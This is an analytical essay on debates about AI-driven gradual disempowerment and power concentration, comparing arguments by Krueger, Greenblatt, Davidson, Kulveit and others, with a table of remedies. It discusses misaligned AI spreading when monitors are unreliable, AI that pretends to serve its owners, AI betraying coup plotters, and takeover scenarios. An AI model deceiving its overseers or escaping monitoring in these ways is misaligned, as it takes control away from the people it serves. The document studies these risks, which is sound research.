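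Punishing misaligned AI systems could keep the population aligned. Suppose aligned systems leave people 10% of their resources, while misaligned ones leave them nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned system half the time and take 40% of its resources, it loses 20% on average. This is more than the 10% it saves, so misaligned systems die out. If the monitors took only 10%, the average loss would be 5% and misaligned systems would spread. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they become less reliable as misaligned systems spread. Even with the 40% penalty, misaligned systems would then take over once they made up more than half of the population.

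### How people might respond

In these models, people can rescue AI, bargain with it or punish it, but they don't form unions or political movements. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* has a similar weakness, as does a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. Both accounts, it says, include feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that could slow or reverse the process. The missing mechanisms are social ones, such as protest, political conflict and differences between countries. The criticism is therefore compatible with Krueger's view that competition pressures people to hand over control.

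There are already small examples of resistance, such as the American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023. People who lose work or independence to AI might form larger movements, while those whose jobs depend on AI companies might organise to defend the companies. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so people in one place might keep control that people elsewhere have given up.

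Organised resistance could change the result of Krueger's model if it forced both teams to accept the same limit, but protesters may have influence over only one team. If voters in one country made its companies keep humans in charge, foreign rivals could gain from the delay. *Why do we need social singularity?* also acknowledges that the machine-breaking protests of nineteenth-century England often had little lasting effect, and describes how early choices about technology can become hard to reverse. This could preserve a bad arrangement as easily as a good one.

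The critique gives a good reason to doubt that a gradual loss of control is inevitable, since people would probably notice and object. But it includes no estimate of how often they would succeed in stopping it.

### Who owns what the AI keeps

The models are weaker evidence against the share-preservation claim than they first appear, because the claim is about AI that works for an owner. In Chassang's game, humans lose whatever beer the agents keep, since nobody owns the farms. An aligned agent with an owner would invest the beer it kept on the owner's behalf, and the owner could drink more later. An agent that reinvested everything could therefore be perfectly aligned and grow as fast as a selfish one.

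Similarly, Lo and Zhao's helpful systems provide services to the public, such as public health. An AI that spent everything on expanding its owner's business would grow as fast as their self-directed type, but its owner would still control the business. AI that served only its owner would therefore avoid the 5% disadvantage that, in their example, would fall on AI that served the public.

Owners would also decide which systems to copy. If they found one keeping resources for itself, they could replace it with one that did what they wanted. This selection would favor AI that served its owners, although it could also favor AI that was good at pretending to serve them.

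Competition could still hurt owners who insisted on checking their AI carefully. If the checks slowed their growth by 5% in every round, they would fall behind less careful owners as quickly as the helpful systems fell behind in the 50-round example. They would lose most of their share, which would go to the less careful owners if those owners' AI turned out to be aligned, and to the AI itself if it didn't.

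Greenblatt therefore seems right that competition alone need not take control away from owners who know their AI is aligned. Krueger's argument is stronger when owners can't be sure their AI is aligned, especially if a small lead is enough to win and rivals can't agree on common checks.

Even owners who keep control may not look after anyone else. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other side in his bargaining model is the people who control the AI, and α measures how much they care about everybody else. In another of his examples, a small group controls something that the AI can't get elsewhere. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, that group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI hardly needs what the group controls. Much earlier than that, everyone else needs the AI to care about them or has to depend on how the small group treats them.

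## Why critics treat power concentration as a separate problem

The share-preservation claim can fail even when every AI system does what its principal wants. Several critics conclude that power concentration is a separate problem that needs its own research and safeguards. The failed premises alone don't support that conclusion, because they show only that this kind of alignment is not enough to preserve everyone's share. A better kind of alignment might be enough, or people might be able to use aligned AI to solve whatever problems remained.

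The critics therefore also have to claim that better alignment would not fix the failure, that the remedies differ from what alignment researchers already do, and that the work is too urgent to leave until AI can help with it. They also assume that extreme concentration would be bad, which few people in this debate dispute. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that a small group with unchecked power could commit atrocities that most people would have stopped, or could permanently impose its present moral views. A government run by AI could keep pursuing a dictator's values after the dictator died. She mentions some grounds for hope, for instance that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents, but does not find them compelling.

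### What better alignment would leave unrepaired

Better alignment would help most with the pressure to give up control. Krueger's careful owners fall behind because they have to check whether they can trust their AI, and they would have much less to check if researchers could prove that it was aligned. People who now get flattering advice would also benefit, if companies offered honest advisers and people chose them. But better alignment would not give savings to a worker who has none, or give an ordinary citizen command of an army. A developer with a perfectly aligned model could still keep it to itself. So the critics' first claim is true of some of the failures and mostly false of others.

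It also depends on what "aligned" means. Replying to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit distinguished two senses. In the weaker sense, an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and does not grossly mishandle conflicts among those wants. In the stronger sense, it does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Kulveit accepted that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment in the stronger sense, but not in the weaker one, which is closer to ordinary usage. Adopting the stronger sense would make the first claim false by definition, but it would not make the problem easier, because a company that could build AI to serve itself would still have to decide to build AI that served everybody.

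Alignment in the weaker sense could even make concentration more likely. Besides making coups easier, it could give leaders an obedient AI workforce that they would not have to persuade. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business. As 80,000 Hours points out, whoever leads such a workforce has to persuade it that what they are doing is at least acceptable.

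Unreliable AI may also deter people from seizing power, because it could turn on them. Suppose a minister values their current position at 60, on a scale from 0 (losing everything) to 100 (complete control of the country). A coup with obedient AI would succeed 80% of the time, giving it an expected value of 80, so the minister attempts it. If the minister thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI would betray them, the expected value falls to 56, and they don't attempt it. Alignment research that removed the risk of betrayal would make the coup attractive again.

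Developers still have reason to align AI, because a system that might betray a plotter might also betray everyone else, and an overconfident plotter would go ahead anyway. But progress on alignment does not automatically help prevent power concentration, unless developers also train aligned systems to refuse to help people seize power.

### Whether all humans could lose their influence

People who reject the share-preservation claim disagree about where the lost influence would go. Tom Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He therefore sees it as a useful way of looking at those two dangers, but doubts that it is an important third one. He can imagine all humans losing their influence after researchers solve technical alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than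 extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe.

The guess is only a ratio between two probabilities. If extreme concentration had a 20% chance, for example, the chance that all humans are disempowered despite solved alignment would be about 2%. Davidson had spent a couple of days on the subject and described his notes as very rough, so the exact number deserves little weight.

Davidson argued that a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that perhaps dozens of people control them. Like Greenblatt, he expected these people to use truthful AI to protect their own power. They could punish anyone who broke an agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly. In the worst case, he suggested, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

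Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users because users prefer it, and then avoid admitting this even internally, leaving their own executives without truthful AI. Governments might want AI that justified whatever they were doing to compete. The few people who insisted on the truth could still use strategy-stealing to keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be under 1%, and if people voted on how to use distant stars, the truth-seekers would be outvoted. Davidson found this case more persuasive than he had expected, but he still doubted that the danger was large, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

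Greenblatt's argument about AI advisers led him to a similar view. He worried that if researchers solved alignment, some humans would use AI to gain power over the rest. He thought this differed from the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and seemed to call for substantially different remedies.

Another commenter on that paper found the argument for power concentration the more robust one, and asked for a follow-up devoted to it. The commenter thought total disempowerment was unlikely as long as the world kept three properties:

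- AI is aligned well enough that its creators can prevent it from lying blatantly or tampering with measurements. The commenter called this "baseline alignment".
- No powerful society gives AI strong rights, especially property rights, before people are fairly confident that it is aligned.
- No country comes to think that a war with a real chance of destroying humanity would be a good idea.

While these conditions hold, owners can see what their AI is doing and change it, and politicians can campaign against policies that are starving their voters. The commenter wanted one plausible story in which power ended up with AI whose values no human endorsed, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

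One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this but thought serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three properties fully breaking down. Businesses can do great harm without telling an outright lie. Competition could push people to let AI make decisions whether or not AI had legal rights. A chief executive who noticed their company doing something harmful to keep up with its rivals could stop the company, but not the rivals. This is a fair description of how harm can continue after people notice it, but it doesn't give the story the commenter asked for, since the companies in it still have owners who receive the profits.

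Kulveit answered that owners and leaders control much less than they appear to. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a real say over the money, and it still acts in the monarch's name. Kulveit thought that presidents and shareholders could likewise keep their titles while their institutions stopped depending on them.

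He put this as a dilemma for anyone who expects aligned AI to protect a country's leaders. If the government's AI systems are aligned with the state in general, they could end up running it, with officials merely approving what the AI proposes and no human holding real power. If the systems are aligned with a particular person, such as the president, that person becomes a dictator, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why leaders would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

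The history of kings only partly supports Kulveit's argument. Another reader pointed out that monarchs noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. The example supports the claim that a formal title guarantees little, but the kings lost their influence to other people, which is closer to Davidson's picture than to a state that serves nobody.

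According to a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the paper's defenders had not said which of two outcomes they expect. Most people might never get AI aligned with them, even if it cost nothing extra to make, or people might lose their influence even if everyone had such AI. In the first case, the main problem is how AI is distributed, which is close to what Davidson and Greenblatt worry about. Only the second case requires institutions to escape everyone's control.

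The two outcomes may also become harder to tell apart over time. Another *Gradual Disempowerment* author granted that the paper should perhaps have covered power grabs, but asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as one. When change is slow, someone who wants power and someone who only wants to avoid being outcompeted may do the same things. Davidson similarly conceded that elites might let markets and competition disempower everyone else without setting out to seize power, and he counted this as a new route to concentration.

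### What each diagnosis recommends

These disagreements matter in practice because each account of where influence goes leads to different work.

| Diagnosis | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes power | Research on alignment, and audits of what AI systems are really trying to do |
| A few people seize power with AI | AI that refuses to help with coups, tests for secret loyalties, protection for whistleblowers, shared access to the best systems |
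| Most people lose power because nobody needs their work | AI representatives, wider ownership of capital, public pressure while people still have leverage |
| Institutions stop serving any humans | Research on how whole societies stay responsive to people, and limits on handing decisions to AI |

The critics' second claim, that the remedies differ, is mostly right. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends safeguards, such as principles against attacking civilians, to stop military systems from taking part in a coup. Those safeguards would not help workers who had lost their wages. A public investment fund might help them, but it would not stop a coup.

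But the remedies also overlap. An audit for hidden goals can find them whether an executive planted them or they arose by accident in training. Better security inside AI companies makes it harder for anyone to tamper with a model. Drago and Laine recommend defences against biological attack partly because they think the political response to a catastrophe would probably bring on the intelligence curse.

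Some remedies reduce one risk but may increase another. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official to do so. Davidson also objected to keeping people in charge of every decision once there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned, because he thought AI would then often make better decisions than humans. If he is right, keeping people in charge to guard against institutions that serve nobody could leave people worse governed.

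In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt ranked mandatory interoperability first. Companies would have to give outside firms enough access to retrain their models, not just write instructions for them. To ensure this access, each company might give its models to several secure third parties. Many firms could then compete to offer versions aligned with individual users, while the original developer still earned money from its model. Separate safeguards would block uses such as designing biological weapons, but the developer could not use its terms of service to control everyone else.

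His second choice was an aligned AI representative for every person, and his third was greater public awareness. He thought the problem would be mostly solved if representatives helped people use the power they currently have. He ranked open-source AI lower because he considered it dangerous at high capability levels and hard to keep competitive. He favoured redistributing wealth but thought there was less to gain from working on it now.

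Several readers responded to this list. One argued that representatives would arrive too late, because ordinary people would already have lost by the time using AI well no longer took skill. Until then, corporate lawyers and government departments would get far more out of it than someone with little spare time and no expertise. The same reader asked what a representative could do for a labourer with nothing to bargain with. Another answered that the powerful compete with one another, and that those who need allies might offer the labourer something in return for support. A third noted that AI companies gain power from their profits and from private use of their newest models, and that a right to retrain the public versions would not obviously reduce either source of power.

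The objection about bargaining seems the strongest. A representative can help someone use influence but can't create it, so Greenblatt's second proposal works best for people who still have work, votes or capital. Davidson's notes contain one idea for people who have none of these, which resembles Trammell and Patel's proposal to redistribute capital. A government could give everyone money raised by taxing AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the income it earned. But people who spent all of that income would still lose their share to owners who reinvested their own income.

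Researchers have not settled which of these routes matters most. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar called her account an interim overview rather than a consensus. Some researchers worry mainly about the head of an AI company taking over, and others about a head of state. She wished people better understood the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, because many work on measures that help with only one of them. These differences weaken the idea that concentration is a single separate problem, since even if people agree on the danger, each route may need quite different safeguards.

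### Whether the work can wait

Davidson agreed with the critics that the risk of coups is urgent, but he disagreed about slow change. He concluded that most of the work on a gradual loss of influence could wait, because people would have more time to respond to it. He added that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have an enormous incentive to fix it.

That last point does not apply to power concentration. People who are gaining power have a reason to let the process continue, and they would probably have the best AI. Waiting is therefore more reasonable for the disempowerment of all humans, which Davidson thinks unlikely, than for a slow concentration of power, which he takes more seriously. The critics' third claim seems correct for coups and fairly strong for any remedy that depends on leverage people are about to lose.

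Some measures also take time to develop. Responding to Greenblatt, Rudolf Laine argued that governments may be very reluctant to adopt new ways of coordinating until it is too late, so somebody should try them on a smaller scale first. Greenblatt wanted the public to understand the danger early enough to negotiate while people still had power, though he suspected that AI might advance too quickly for this to help much. If he is right about the speed, we have even less reason to expect a gradual problem that people will have time to study.

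### The case against a separate effort

Even if all three claims hold, other work might come first. Greenblatt thinks technical misalignment is quite likely to disempower all humans, so he concentrates on it, and 80,000 Hours also ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem. These priorities affect how to divide effort between the two problems, but the problems are still separate. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-driven power concentration, fewer of them full time. The only public round of grants she knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million. With so few people involved, one more could make a large difference even if misalignment is the greater danger.

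People disagree about the odds. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* estimated a 40% or so chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and about a 10% chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI after developers had taken precautions. The first figure can't be compared with Davidson's tenfold estimate because it combines several outcomes. Neither comes from a model or a survey.

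Another objection is that concentrated power is an old problem that law and politics already deal with, well or badly. The researcher David Manheim wrote in the comments on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025) that even a majority of citizens can't reliably get a company to switch off a data centre. Companies already break laws, and he thought this had little to do with AI. David Krueger replied that it has had more to do with AI in the last couple of years, and that it also has to do with older technologies that turn money into influence. Krueger saw gradual disempowerment as a continuation of past trends, but said that his co-author David Duvenaud would put more emphasis on what changes once humans become redundant.

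Manheim's point makes it harder to say what people stand to lose, since many have little control now. But today's inequality is mild compared with what the critics fear. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. Hadshar accepts that existing institutions may be enough, because voters, journalists and most powerful people will fight to keep what they have. But she doubts whether those institutions will be fast enough, since checks and balances developed over centuries among people who all worked at human pace.

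The strongest objection is that spreading power could make other dangers worse. Concentrating all power in one country would ease the pressure to neglect safety, keep dangerous systems in fewer hands, and rule out a war between great powers. Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and better alignment can reduce these risks without a dictatorship. She adds that the process of one country gaining all power may be more dangerous than the result, because rivals who expect to lose everything have reason to take big risks.

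Rivalry between the United States and China makes this choice harder. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant argued that an American victory in the race to build powerful AI would be less likely to concentrate power than a Chinese one, because the United States is a democracy. Another replied that a country's behaviour after winning would depend more on the size of its advantage than on its history. The first argument may well be right about which victory would be worse, but it still gives each side a reason to concentrate control of AI at home. Safeguards against a coup would then matter most in the countries whose governments felt least able to accept them.

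Efforts to prevent concentration can also backfire. Publishing detailed accounts of how a small group could take over may give such a group ideas, and leaders who believe everyone else is planning to seize power may try to do it first. Hadshar therefore advises most people to keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly, and prefers measures that a would-be ruler could not easily exploit, such as audits and transparency rules.
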